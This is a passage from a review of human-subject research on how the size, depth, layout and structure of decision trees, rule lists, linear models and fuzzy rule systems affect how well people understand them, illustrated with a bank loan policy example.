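The small models were faster to use, but accuracy did not follow the same order. It was highest with MARS and Bayesian Rule Sets and lowest with Bayesian rule lists, even though the lists had fewer conditions than three of the other four methods. Wang suspects that the "else if" structure made the lists harder. This is consistent with an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), cited by Lage and colleagues, in which people described the behaviour of rule sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists.

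Still, the quiz is weak evidence about the effect of size. The five methods differ in structure and content as well as length, so no comparison between them isolates size. Wang writes that the other four methods produce unordered rules, but the paper's introduction lists Ripper among the ordered methods, which undermines the explanation for the low accuracy of lists. A MARS condition can hold several values, so the model's ten conditions may be as much to read as a larger number of ordinary ones. With two predictions per model, a student who misread a single rule could lose half the marks for that method.

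A good display can make longer lists workable. A small user test of *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool that shows a rule list as a grid with one column for each feature, included six graduate students in computer science. Participants used a list of 20 rules, twice the length of the longest alien model, with one to three conditions per rule. They averaged about 74 seconds on each of 12 tasks and were right most of the time, but slowed down when a task required finding and comparing several rules. The test shows that such people can handle 20 rules with help from software, but because everyone used the same list, it doesn't show how the last ten rules affected their speed or accuracy.

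### Whether accuracy breaks down at some size

Recent experiments have mostly tested one model or a narrow range of sizes. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people worked out which moves a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers used a single tree to keep the burden on participants low.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared trees of only two sizes, depth two and depth three. The larger trees could have at most eight leaves, and so eight rules. The 340 participants, recruited online, predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Depending on their group, they had help from a tree, a list of *weights* (numbers by which to multiply each property before adding up the results), or a mixture of both. They saw either three or six weights.

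Model size had no significant effect on accuracy, which is unsurprising with such small models. The test was also not very sensitive, because the researchers divided the participants by form of help, model size and type of data, which left fewer than 30 people per group on average. They had screened out another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the result again applies to people who found the task manageable.

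Whether participants could see the tree mattered far more. With the tree on the screen, people in the rules groups predicted the network's answer correctly in 79% of mushroom cases and 75% of wine cases. When they had to rely on memory, both figures fell to 64%. (Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored only 90%, because the trees did not always agree with the network.) People who used weights showed no significant drop. Designers who expect people to apply rules from memory should therefore not rely on experiments that kept the model in view, such as those with the aliens.

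Larger models lower people's accuracy in some settings. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) in which people simulated longer models of house prices less accurately. Those models produced a price instead of choosing between answers, which leaves more room for small errors.

The idea of an outright breaking point comes from research on whether people can learn from machine-discovered rules. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports a test with rules for winning a simple board game in one, two or three moves. Explanations based on the three-move rules, which were the most complex, left people with a worse understanding than they had without explanations. The one-move rules brought no significant benefit. The researchers conclude that explanations help only within a "cognitive window". The rules must be simple enough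 for people to learn and must save effort compared with what people would work out for themselves.

This would be a real limit, rather than a steady increase in difficulty with each added line, because beyond it people would do better without the rules. But winning in three moves is also harder than winning in one, so the test varied the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a 2022 paper on the order in which people should learn such rules, still presents both edges of the window as conjectures. It ties the upper edge to the number of possible rules a learner must search, which depends on the number of concepts and the length of the rules. A loan officer who has the bank's written policy doesn't need to search for rules, so even a confirmed limit of this kind would be more relevant to training new staff than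 to reading a printed model.

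## How much of the model a person has to read

For an applicant with a missed payment, an officer using the bank's tree answers one question and stops at "refuse". For an applicant with a clean record, two years in work and an income of 55,000, the officer has to answer four. Both cases use the same six-leaf tree, so its size can't explain the difference. Two trees of the same size can also differ in how many questions the officer usually has to answer, if one puts the common cases closer to the root.

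### Question depth

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey that measured this effect. It defines *question depth* as the depth of the deepest leaf that a person must reach to answer a question about a tree. The paper reports the answers to 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal or bird. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves, depths of 2 to 7, and two to four branches at each fork. The 69 respondents were researchers, faculty staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. All of them completed the first task, and 52 completed the whole survey.

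Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers.

| Task | Questions | Average response time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal from a list of its properties | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which properties would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
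| Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

To isolate the effect of question depth, the researchers compared questions that differed by one step in depth while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. In the classification task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, which appeared mainly when the question was already deep or the forks were wide. The two effects were closer in size when respondents had to check a statement or find an unusual property, because those tasks require looking at more of the tree.

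Question depth had no effect on accuracy in the classification task, where almost everyone answered correctly. In the other three tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but not significantly. The subject matter may have helped, since someone who reads that an animal has feathers and two legs can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. Statements containing "not" took longer to check and led to more mistakes, and this effect was larger than that of any feature of the tree, including extra depth, leaves or branches.

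Some evidence suggests that accuracy falls on longer paths through unfamiliar material. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people recruited online worked out the predictions of a decision tree, a model with weights and a small neural network from meaningless numbers, such as a = −80 and b = 200. Of the 930 people whose answers the researchers kept, 77% got the tree's prediction right, compared with 97.6% in the animal survey.

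Slack and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations a computer performs for a given input. In their example tree, one input reaches a leaf at depth 5 after 17 operations and another reaches a leaf at depth 10 after 32. Each test takes three operations and the leaf takes two more, so for a tree the count depends only on question depth. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. The researchers graph the drop in accuracy but don't test its statistical significance, and the trees came from four different datasets, so depth may not be the only cause.

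They also suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, because participants did badly on neural networks of that size. A tree would need a depth of about 33 to reach 100 operations. But simulating a neural network mostly involves multiplying and adding decimals, which is much harder than checking whether one number is larger than another, as a tree requires, so the limit is of little use for designing trees.

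### Why the number of leaves still predicts the ratings

Piltaver and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how hard each of the 11 trees was to understand. The average ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57), which seems to contradict the importance of question depth. When respondents compared a tree of 4 leaves with one of 10, over 90% found the smaller one easier.

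Both results can be true because the tasks required different amounts of reading. Respondents classifying an animal follow one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. Those rating a tree have no animal to classify, so they would naturally judge the whole drawing, and the number of leaves is a good measure of how much they have to read.

The figure of 0.57 also concerns only the longest path in each tree. A tree can have one long path for a rare case and short paths for everything else, so that most questions about it involve only a short path. With only 11 trees, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the ratings are weak evidence that tree depth matters at all. Respondents also showed little preference when they directly compared two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4. Their average preference was 0.15 on a scale from −3 to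 3.

The 0.97 also needs some caution, because it describes averages over 52 people, which hide individual disagreements, and comes from trees chosen to differ in their number of leaves. Still, for trees of this size, it supports using the number of leaves to predict how hard the whole model will look. An auditor is in a similar position to these raters, while a loan officer who handles one application at a time is closer to the people in the classification task.

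### Two measures that include depth

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures of a tree that take the depth of every leaf into account:

- C1 = the sum, over all leaves, of weight × depth
- C2 = the sum, over all leaves, of weight × the total number of branches at the forks on the path to that leaf

The designer chooses the weights. All leaves count equally if every weight is 1, but leaves that more cases reach count for more if each weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf. The bank's tree illustrates this with invented numbers of applicants.

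| Leaf | Depth | Branches at the forks on the path | Applicants per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment: refuse | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Five or more years in work, debt below 20,000: approve | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| Five or more years in work, higher debt: refuse | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Less than five years, income 40,000 or below: refuse | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Less than five years, higher income, debt below 10,000: approve | 4 | 8 | 10 |
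| Less than five years, higher income, higher debt: refuse | 4 | 8 | 5 |

With equal weights, C1 is 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18, the total rule length when the tree is read as rules. With the shares of applicants as weights, C1 is 2.35, the average number of tests an officer goes through per applicant. If another branch of the bank uses the same tree, but only 10 in 100 of its applicants have missed a payment and the rest divide among the other leaves in the same proportions, the average rises to about 3.0. Its officers then read over a quarter more per applicant.

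In a tree with only two-way forks, C2 is always twice C1, so the two measures compare trees differently only when some forks are wider. A single fork with three leaves has a C1 of 3 and a C2 of 9. Two successive two-way forks with three leaves have a C1 of 5 and a C2 of 10. The single wide fork is therefore much simpler by C1 but only slightly simpler by C2.

With equal weights, the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with C2 and 0.74 with C1. Weighting by the share of cases raised the correlation for C2 to 0.94. Neither measure did better than counting leaves, which is unsurprising because the researchers compared both measures only with ratings of whole trees. Weighting by the share of cases makes most sense for predicting how long people take to work through a stream of real cases, which the survey did not test.

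### Experts and students

The survey also compared 20 data-mining experts with 41 students who had taken at least an introductory course in the subject. One expert and 15 students did only the classification task. In that task, experts typically took 13 seconds and were right 99% of the time. Students took about two seconds longer and were three times as likely to make a mistake, but they still made very few.

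The gap between experts and students widened in harder tasks. When respondents had to say what would put an animal into a different class, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. When they had to find an unusual property, the figures were 89% and 64%. Both tasks require thinking about several branches at once, so experience may matter most when following a single path isn't enough. However, the two groups did equally well at checking statements, which also often involves more than one path.

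The experts all had doctorates, so their advantage may come partly from general education rather than practice with trees. Either way, data scientists who set a size limit by their own judgement are likely to set it too high for other people. Even the students in this survey had studied data mining, which most loan officers have not.

### Rules that are shorter than their paths

The number of tests on a path can overstate how long the resulting rule is. Suppose a path in a tree requires debt to be below 40,000, then below 20,000, then at least 5,000, and finally below 10,000. All four tests reduce to "debt is at least 5,000 and below 10,000".

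Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, propose a measure that reflects this. The *explanation size* of a leaf is the number of different features tested on the path to it, so the path above has a depth of 4 but an explanation size of 1. They compare two trees of the same size and similar accuracy. The tree from CART, a standard learner, needs ranges for three features to describe one large group of cases. Their tree needs a range for only one feature to describe a group of about the same size with the same prediction.

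Most tree learners choose each test by how well it separates the classes, whether or not the path already tests the same feature. Souza and colleagues' program favors reuse. It gives each possible test a score, where lower is better, and multiplies the score by 0.97 if the feature has already appeared on the path. It therefore chooses a feature already on the path whenever that feature is nearly as good as a new one. Across 20 datasets, with a maximum depth of six, explanations averaged 2.93 features, against 3.97 for CART. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.2%, but the new method was 7 percentage points more accurate on one dataset and 3 points less accurate on another.

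The researchers also proved that at least one tree with the smallest possible explanation size (taking the worst leaf) has a depth of at most twice the minimum depth plus log₂ n, where n is the number of cases the tree has to classify correctly. With 1,024 cases and a minimum depth of 5, the limit is 20.

The proof starts from a tree in which each fork separates all the values of one feature at once, so no path tests the same feature twice. It then replaces each fork with a series of yes-or-no tests on that feature, which makes paths longer but adds no new features to them. Putting the larger groups near the top of each series keeps the added length small. A second proof shows that for some datasets, no tree has both the fewest features per rule and the fewest tests per path, so a designer may have to choose between them.

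Merging the tests helps a person who receives the finished rule, such as an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused. An officer who walks down the tree still has to go through all four tests of debt, and Piltaver and colleagues found that each further step takes time. Souza and colleagues did not test either use with readers. Their measure counts a range as one feature even though the reader has to check two limits, so a rule with an explanation size of 1 can contain two conditions.

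Some tests on a path are unnecessary even after merging, such as the test of years in work on one of the bank tree's paths to approval. That feature is still included in the explanation size. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can have arbitrarily many unnecessary features. They also found unnecessary tests in trees from many learners, including ones that guarantee the best tree by their own criterion.

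A program can remove these tests in negligible time, but a person can't easily do the same, because the path doesn't show which tests are unnecessary. The officer would have to check whether the other branches lead to the same answer. The path to approval therefore takes four tests to follow, but three conditions are enough to justify the decision afterwards. Limits on explanation length and tree depth are therefore separate, even when both apply to the same model.

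### Models that people have to read in full

Readers can skip parts of a tree or a rule list, but not of a linear model, where every weighted feature counts towards the total. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested linear models in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

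The two-feature model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot, then subtracted 260,000. The eight-feature model kept those weights and the subtraction, and added weights for six more properties, such as the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest 100,000 dollars, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked.

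In the first experiment, 1,250 people trained on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result.

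Later papers have simplified this finding. Slack and colleagues write that people simulate models best when the inner calculations are visible, but this is true only of the two-feature model. Lage and colleagues mention the effect of length, but not that the longer model was hardest to simulate when its weights were visible.

The six extra features hardly ever mattered to the rounded price, so participants could have ignored them and used only bathrooms and square footage. Most of them could not have known this. In the alien experiments, a reader could see that a line did not apply and move on, whereas every line of a linear model looks as if it applies. A limit on the number of terms is therefore better justified for models that add up weights than for rule lists. We can't tell from these experiments what the limit should be, because they compared only two sizes.

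Making the model small and showing its weights did not lead people to rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights stayed no closer to its predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights stayed to theirs. The third experiment measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates toward the model's prediction after seeing it. Someone who moved from 800,000 to 1 million after seeing a prediction of 1.2 million would score 0.5, for moving half of the way. These scores also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

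In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of the large model strayed slightly further from its predictions than the other groups did, and their own estimates were worse as a result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing a bad prediction. One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature model priced at about $1.5 million because of the extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone had estimated the price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who received a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

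The researchers attribute this to the weights drawing people's attention away from the apartment itself. The number of features had no strong effect here, though their appendix shows a significant difference between two and eight features for this apartment in the second and third experiments. Even a model small enough to simulate easily can therefore distract people from the case they are judging. Asking an officer for an opinion before showing the model, or flagging unusual applications, may catch more mistakes than removing a few more rules.

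### Why a limit also depends on layout

How much people have to read also depends on whether they can find the relevant part quickly. The layout experiment by Yuan and colleagues, also described in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), tested this with one set of 18 rules. Each rule had up to three conditions, drawn from eight features, and predicted a high or low risk of an invented disease. In a pilot study with real medical features, participants had guessed answers without reading the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals.

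They recruited 338 people online and divided them into four groups. One group saw ordinary lines of text. The other three saw a table in which each feature had its own column, with the conditions written as text, drawn as small coloured boxes, or shown both ways. No group saw the boxes without columns, so the experiment can't show whether graphics alone would help.

Participants answered two kinds of questions. In the first, they saw a property, such as a high calcium level, and had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched it. In the second, they saw a prediction and had to find the most common value of a feature among the rules that led to it. Both require finding and comparing several rules, whereas a person can answer a simulation question by following a single path.

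With ordinary text, each kind of question took about 40 seconds. Columns with text reduced that by 18 seconds for the first kind and 7 for the second, and columns with boxes reduced it by 19 and 11 seconds. Accuracy in every group was within three percentage points of accuracy with ordinary text.

Columns help because a reader looking for calcium can look down one column instead of searching every line. But Yuan and colleagues point out that the conditions of a single rule may end up far apart on the page. Columns could therefore suit an auditor but slow down someone who only needs to read one rule, such as an applicant with a refusal letter.

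A limit such as "at most 18 rules" that makes sense for one layout and one kind of question could be far too strict or too generous for another. If response time grew in proportion to the number of rules, a reader could handle about 33 rules as text in columns in the time that 18 take as ordinary text for the first kind of question, and about 22 for the second. These numbers are only illustrations, because the experiment used only one size of model.

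Ratings also suggest that layout matters as well as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents in the animal survey preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 on average, and 4 leaves to 10 by 1.92. They had seen the drawn style throughout the survey, which may have raised the first figure. Even so, a designer whose users complain that a model is too large should try a better layout before deleting rules, because changing the layout doesn't change the model's predictions.

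## How people rate and rank models of different sizes

Researchers can ask people which model is easier to understand instead of timing them. In the animal survey, average ratings followed the number of leaves almost exactly. Ratings agreed far less in other surveys, including among experts and between models with the same number of rules.

### Ratings, rankings and comparisons

Researchers can ask people to rate each model on a scale, rank several models, or say which of two models is easier to understand.

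Ratings depend heavily on how each person interprets the points of the scale. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) explained each of the five levels in the animal survey they planned in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* by describing how long a tree at that level takes to understand, and how hard it is to remember and to explain to someone else. They also put the ratings after the tasks in which people used the trees, so nobody had to rate a kind of model they had never worked with.

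People who have just used a model seem to judge its difficulty fairly well. Piltaver and colleagues report that in an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues on tables, trees and rules, respondents could clearly tell which questions were hard. Larger models in that experiment lowered people's confidence along with their speed and accuracy.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) relied on opinions alone in *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*. They had students compare decision trees and rule-based models from several learning programs, and turned the answers into scores with the analytic hierarchy process, a method from decision analysis. In its usual form, a person states how many times better one option is than another. Suppose the person rates model A three times as understandable as model B, and B twice as understandable as model C. If they also rate A six times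 as understandable as C, their answers are consistent, and the scores are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the answers are inconsistent, the method calculates the scores that match them best.

The students found trees more understandable than rules. Understandability also fell as models became more complex, but Allahyari and Lavesson could establish this for only one of their two datasets. Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the trees were simple, and suspect that students gave some trees lower scores for contradicting what the students already knew. If so, the scores partly measure how plausible the models seemed.

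Earlier studies have been criticized for using only groups of similar students. In *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019) see an advantage in such groups, because people who have taken the same courses differ less from one another, so the effect of the model is easier to detect. But they want participants to resemble the model's eventual users, and a student comparing trees for a survey has little in common with an officer who has to defend a refusal.

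The scores also cannot establish a maximum size, because they always add up to 1 and so only compare the models with each other. Three models with 3, 5 and 8 rules could receive the same scores as three models with 300, 500 and 800.

### The web poll on fuzzy rules

Much of the research on people's judgements concerns fuzzy rules, whose conditions use graded terms. An income can be "high" to a degree of 0.7 and "medium" to a degree of 0.3. In one common design, a rule applies only as strongly as its weakest condition, and the rule that applies most strongly decides the outcome. If an applicant's income is high to a degree of 0.7 and their debt is low to a degree of 0.4, the rule "if income is high and debt is low, approve" applies to a degree of 0.4. Several rules usually apply to some degree at once, so a reader often has to compare them.

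Designers of fuzzy systems have tried for years to quantify interpretability. The most common index is the number of rules, according to the overview in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* (Alonso, Castiello and Mencar), and total rule length is another standard choice. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez, 2009) reports a web poll that tested whether the indices in use matched what people think. The poll received "a huge diversity of answers".

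On closer comparison, the researchers could sort some of this diversity into profiles, groups of respondents who judged in similar ways. A larger poll would average out differences caused by carelessness or chance, but if groups consistently care about different aspects of a model, an index aimed at the average may fit none of them. They concluded that a single numerical index would not win wide acceptance and called for an index that designers can adapt to the problem and the user's criteria. Their follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, proposed a framework for such an index that arranges the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy and takes the user's preferences into account.

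If an adaptable index is different for each user, though, nobody can use it to check whether one learning program produces simpler models than another. Alonso and colleagues therefore want fixed counts for comparing models of the same problem and adaptable indices for fitting a model to its users.

### An index built from the poll

Alonso and Magdalena (2010), in *HILK++*, used two narrower findings from the poll to build an index for their own rule-learning method. People usually preferred rules without "not", which fits the trouble that "not" caused in the animal survey. They also didn't see a rule's complexity as growing in proportion to its number of conditions.

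The index works in three steps:

- Complexity of a condition = 2 − (number of graded terms the condition covers ÷ number of graded terms the feature has)
- Complexity of a rule = the complexities of its conditions multiplied together
- Complexity of the model = the complexities of its rules added together

Suppose every feature has the three terms "low", "medium" and "high". The condition "income is high" covers one of them, so its complexity is 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67. A rule with two such conditions has a complexity of 2.8, one with three has 4.6, and one with five has 12.9.

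If the bank's policy used graded terms like these, its three rules, with two, three and one conditions, would have a total complexity of about 9.1. The rival bank's two rules, with five conditions each, would have 25.7. The rival's model is 1.7 times as large by total rule length (10 conditions against 6) but 2.8 times as complex by this index, which penalises long rules much more than numerous ones.

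The poll only partly supports this. Growth that isn't proportional could be faster or slower than proportional, and multiplication is just one way to make it faster. The index adds across rules, so a tenth rule raises it by as much as the same rule would if it came second.

The index also partly measures how general a rule is, because a condition that covers more cases gets a lower complexity score. "Income is medium or high" has a complexity of 1.33, less than the 1.67 for "income is high", although it takes longer to read.

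Alonso and Magdalena's formula seems to contain an error in how it treats "not". To penalise "not", they set the number of terms that such a condition covers at the feature's total minus one half. With three terms, "income is not low" then has a complexity of 2 − 2.5/3, or about 1.17, while the equivalent "medium or high" has 1.33. The formula as printed therefore gives a lower complexity to the wording that people disliked. Subtracting one and a half instead would penalise "not" as intended.

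Later work gives another reason to test such formulas on people. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built a tool that calculates various published criteria and compared them with users' judgements. Some criteria captured features that clearly made the rules easier to interpret, while others had less influence than the researchers expected.

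### Equal numbers of rules, unequal ranks

Rule counts poorly predicted experts' opinions in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, a 2019 study by Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues. They surveyed 25 people at a 2017 conference on fuzzy systems in Naples. Each participant received printed cards showing fuzzy systems that identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. Each card had a diagram of the system, its graded terms and its full list of rules.

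The systems came in three designs. A *flat* system has a rule for every combination of terms. With two terms for each of the four measurements, it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, and with three terms it has 81. The other two designs use three small systems with two inputs each, which reduces the totals to 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 9 = 27. In the *parallel* design, two small systems take two measurements each and the third combines their results. In the *serial* design, the first system takes two measurements, and each later one combines the previous result with one more measurement.

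Participants ranked the three designs by interpretability, first with two terms per measurement and then with three.

| Terms per measurement | Design | Rules | People who ranked it most interpretable | People who ranked it least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flat | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | Parallel | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | Serial | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | Flat | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | Parallel | 27 | 18 | 3 |
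| 3 | Serial | 27 | 4 | 10 |

(Some participants apparently gave two designs the same rank, since the first and last places add up to more than 25.)

The parallel and serial systems have the same number of rules and conditions per rule, but 19 people ranked the smaller parallel system first and only 2 ranked the serial one first. An index that counts rules and conditions would have given the two the same score. The flat design's rankings also fell surprisingly little as it grew. It had a third more rules than the other designs with two terms and three times as many with three terms, yet five people still ranked it first, and the number who ranked it last rose only from 12 to 15.

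The split designs pass intermediate results from one small system to the next, much like the named cognitive chunks that slowed people down in the alien experiments. Experts still preferred the parallel design by a wide margin. The two results are compatible, because splitting the larger system removes 54 rules, while the alien chunks saved hardly any text. The experts also judged the designs from cards and didn't have to classify any flowers, so they might still have been slow to use the structure they preferred.

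The study's main weakness as evidence about size is that participants could have ranked the diagrams without reading the rules, which would explain why having 81 rules hurt the rankings so little. They also ranked the designs only within each group of three, so nobody had to say whether a parallel system with 27 rules is easier to understand than a flat one with 16.

### Averages that describe nobody

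Razak and colleagues also asked the 25 participants to rank the three systems by how complex each would be to design. Twelve ranked the flat system with 16 rules the least complex, and 12 ranked it the most complex. Its average rank was exactly 2, although only one participant ranked it in the middle.

Both views were reasonable. A flat system has only one part but the most rules, so people who think of the design work as connecting parts will find it simple, while people who think of it as writing rules will find it complex. The question asked about "complexity" without specifying which meaning to use, so participants had to choose. A survey that asks officers how "simple" a loan policy is could have the same problem.

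People who found a system hard to design also tended to find it hard to interpret, but the link was weak. The correlation was about 0.4 for both flat systems and between 0.05 and 0.32 for the others. Only the two correlations for flat systems were statistically significant (p = 0.036 and 0.042), and neither would remain so after correcting for the six correlations calculated.

Model size can't explain the split between finance staff and AI researchers in *How Simple Can It Get?*, because the number of features stayed fixed across the forms that respondents judged. The loan model used seven features in all four forms (the equation, the directional rule, a points score and a plain count of conditions), and the fraud model used four features in each.

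The analysis covered 14 people from finance and risk management, three of whom also did AI research, and 20 AI researchers. Each person chose a preferred form for each of the two models. The finance group chose the directional rule in about 16 of 28 choices. The AI researchers chose it in about 7 of 40 and mostly preferred points or counts. The groups are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

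Both professions put the equation at the bottom of the list. They rarely chose it, and respondents rated all three rules as easier to understand. A designer could safely drop the equation for either audience, but would have to know who the readers are before choosing among the rest.

The high comprehension scores suggest that the disagreement doesn't come from one group failing to understand. But the questions covered only one condition at a time, for instance whether a high amount of interest received points towards default, so they didn't test whether readers could work out a full prediction. With the points forms, a reader who knows the cut-off values can count the conditions that hold and compare the total with the threshold. The directional rule reads like an ordinary if-then statement, "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" and so on, but the model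 multiplies and divides the actual amounts, and a reader can't reproduce that calculation from the sentence. AI researchers may have preferred the points forms because they could calculate the result, and finance staff may have preferred the directional rule because they could read it aloud to a customer, but participants weren't asked for their reasons.

Respondents also chose without knowing how well each form predicts. The study measures predictive performance on a scale where a perfect ordering of cases by risk scores 1 and a random ordering of the loan cases scores about 0.10.

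| Form | Loan defaults | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Points | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Count of conditions | 0.300 | 0.291 |

The forms that AI researchers preferred were by far the worst at finding defaults and fraud. Some of those researchers would probably have changed their minds after seeing these scores. What people prefer without knowing a model's accuracy is a poor guide to what they would agree to use, since they consider both form and accuracy when deciding whether to adopt a model.

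### Structure without a change in size

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) kept size fixed and tested what else makes a solution easy to understand. They gave people packing problems with seven to nine items of different sizes and four to six bins, where the aim is to pack as much as possible. Such a problem often has several equally good solutions. A computer found them, and participants saw two at a time, chose the one they found easier to understand, and said whether it was "definitely" or "slightly" easier.

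The researchers first refined their measures on one group of 73 people and then tested them on 73 others, recruited online. Everyone practised on seven packing problems before judging 25 pairs. Three properties predicted their choices:

- The solution resembled what a person would get with a simple step-by-step packing method.
- The items and bins appeared in order of size.
- The individual bins had simple contents, such as a few items that nearly filled the bin.

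The first two properties were most strongly associated with people's choices. People decided faster when two solutions differed more in how closely they followed the simple method, but the other two properties had no reliable effect on speed. None of the three was reliably linked to where people looked on the screen.

Some of this probably carries over to rules. Sorting a rule set, for example by grouping all the rules about debt, doesn't reduce accuracy and is similar to sorting items by size. The layout experiments with rules in columns also suggest that arrangement matters. A model that checks things in the order an officer would, starting with missed payments, would be the counterpart of a familiar packing method. This kind of familiarity is close to plausibility, because it depends on what the reader already believes about how to do the job.

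The comparison doesn't extend to how people use packing solutions and loan policies. A packing solution is a finished answer to one problem, and a person can take it in all at once, whereas a loan policy has to give answers for new applicants, and the reader needs to follow its conditions to get them. A designer also can't use the study to work out how many extra rules a good order is worth, because both solutions in a pair dealt with the same items and bins.

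Pegler and colleagues included a check that would be useful in surveys about rules. Three of the pairs were linked, so that someone who found solution A easier than B, and B easier than C, should also have found A easier than C. Someone who instead found C easier than A has no consistent order of difficulty, but would have to give one if asked to rank the solutions.

### An order without a point of refusal

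For many purposes, a designer needs only a ranking. If a learning program produces two equally accurate models, and most loan officers find the first easier to understand, the bank should use the first. Razak and colleagues chose rankings because the web poll had shown that people feel much more confident ranking systems than giving them numerical marks.

A ranking can't show how many rules people will accept. Suppose two officers both rank models with 3, 8 and 20 rules in that order, from easiest to hardest. The first officer would use any of the three, while the second would refuse any model with more than three rules. Their rankings are identical, and collecting rankings from more officers would not reveal the difference.

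Ratings come a little closer to measuring what people will accept, since a person who calls a model "very difficult to comprehend" is presumably reluctant to use it. But an auditor may accept a very difficult model because their job is to check it, and an officer may reject an easy one because it refuses too many good customers. Ratings also tend to depend on the other models in the survey. The largest trees in the animal survey had 11 leaves, and a tree with 10 would probably have received a better rating among trees with 50.

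Neither the packing study nor the ranking at the Naples conference let people reject all the options. Participants in the packing study had to lean towards one of the two solutions, even if both were confusing. In Naples, an expert who considered all three iris systems unusable could have given the same ranking as one who would happily have worked with 81 rules.

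## When people prefer longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that when two rules predict equally well, people may find the longer one more plausible. Size limits, by contrast, are based on the assumption that people would rather have less to read, other things being equal. Fürnkranz and colleagues do accept that learning programs need a preference for short rules, since a program without one could write a separate, highly specific rule for every past case.

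### Rules that identify and rules that describe

The rule "If an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo. Ryszard Michalski, an early researcher on rule learning, called such rules *discriminative*. A *characteristic* rule for elephants lists what they have in common: they are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the longer description is often more useful, for instance to a company that wants to know what a group of its customers is like.

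Two rule lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms illustrate the difference. The usual scoring method favours conditions that quickly exclude edible mushrooms, and it produces 11 rules with 13 conditions in total. Most of these rules test a single property, such as a foul smell. An alternative method favours conditions that keep as many poisonous mushrooms as possible at each step, and it produces 7 rules with 35 conditions. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists identify 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without including an edible one.

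Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rules look more convincing, but this is only an intuition. A mushroom picker might well consider a foul smell a better warning.

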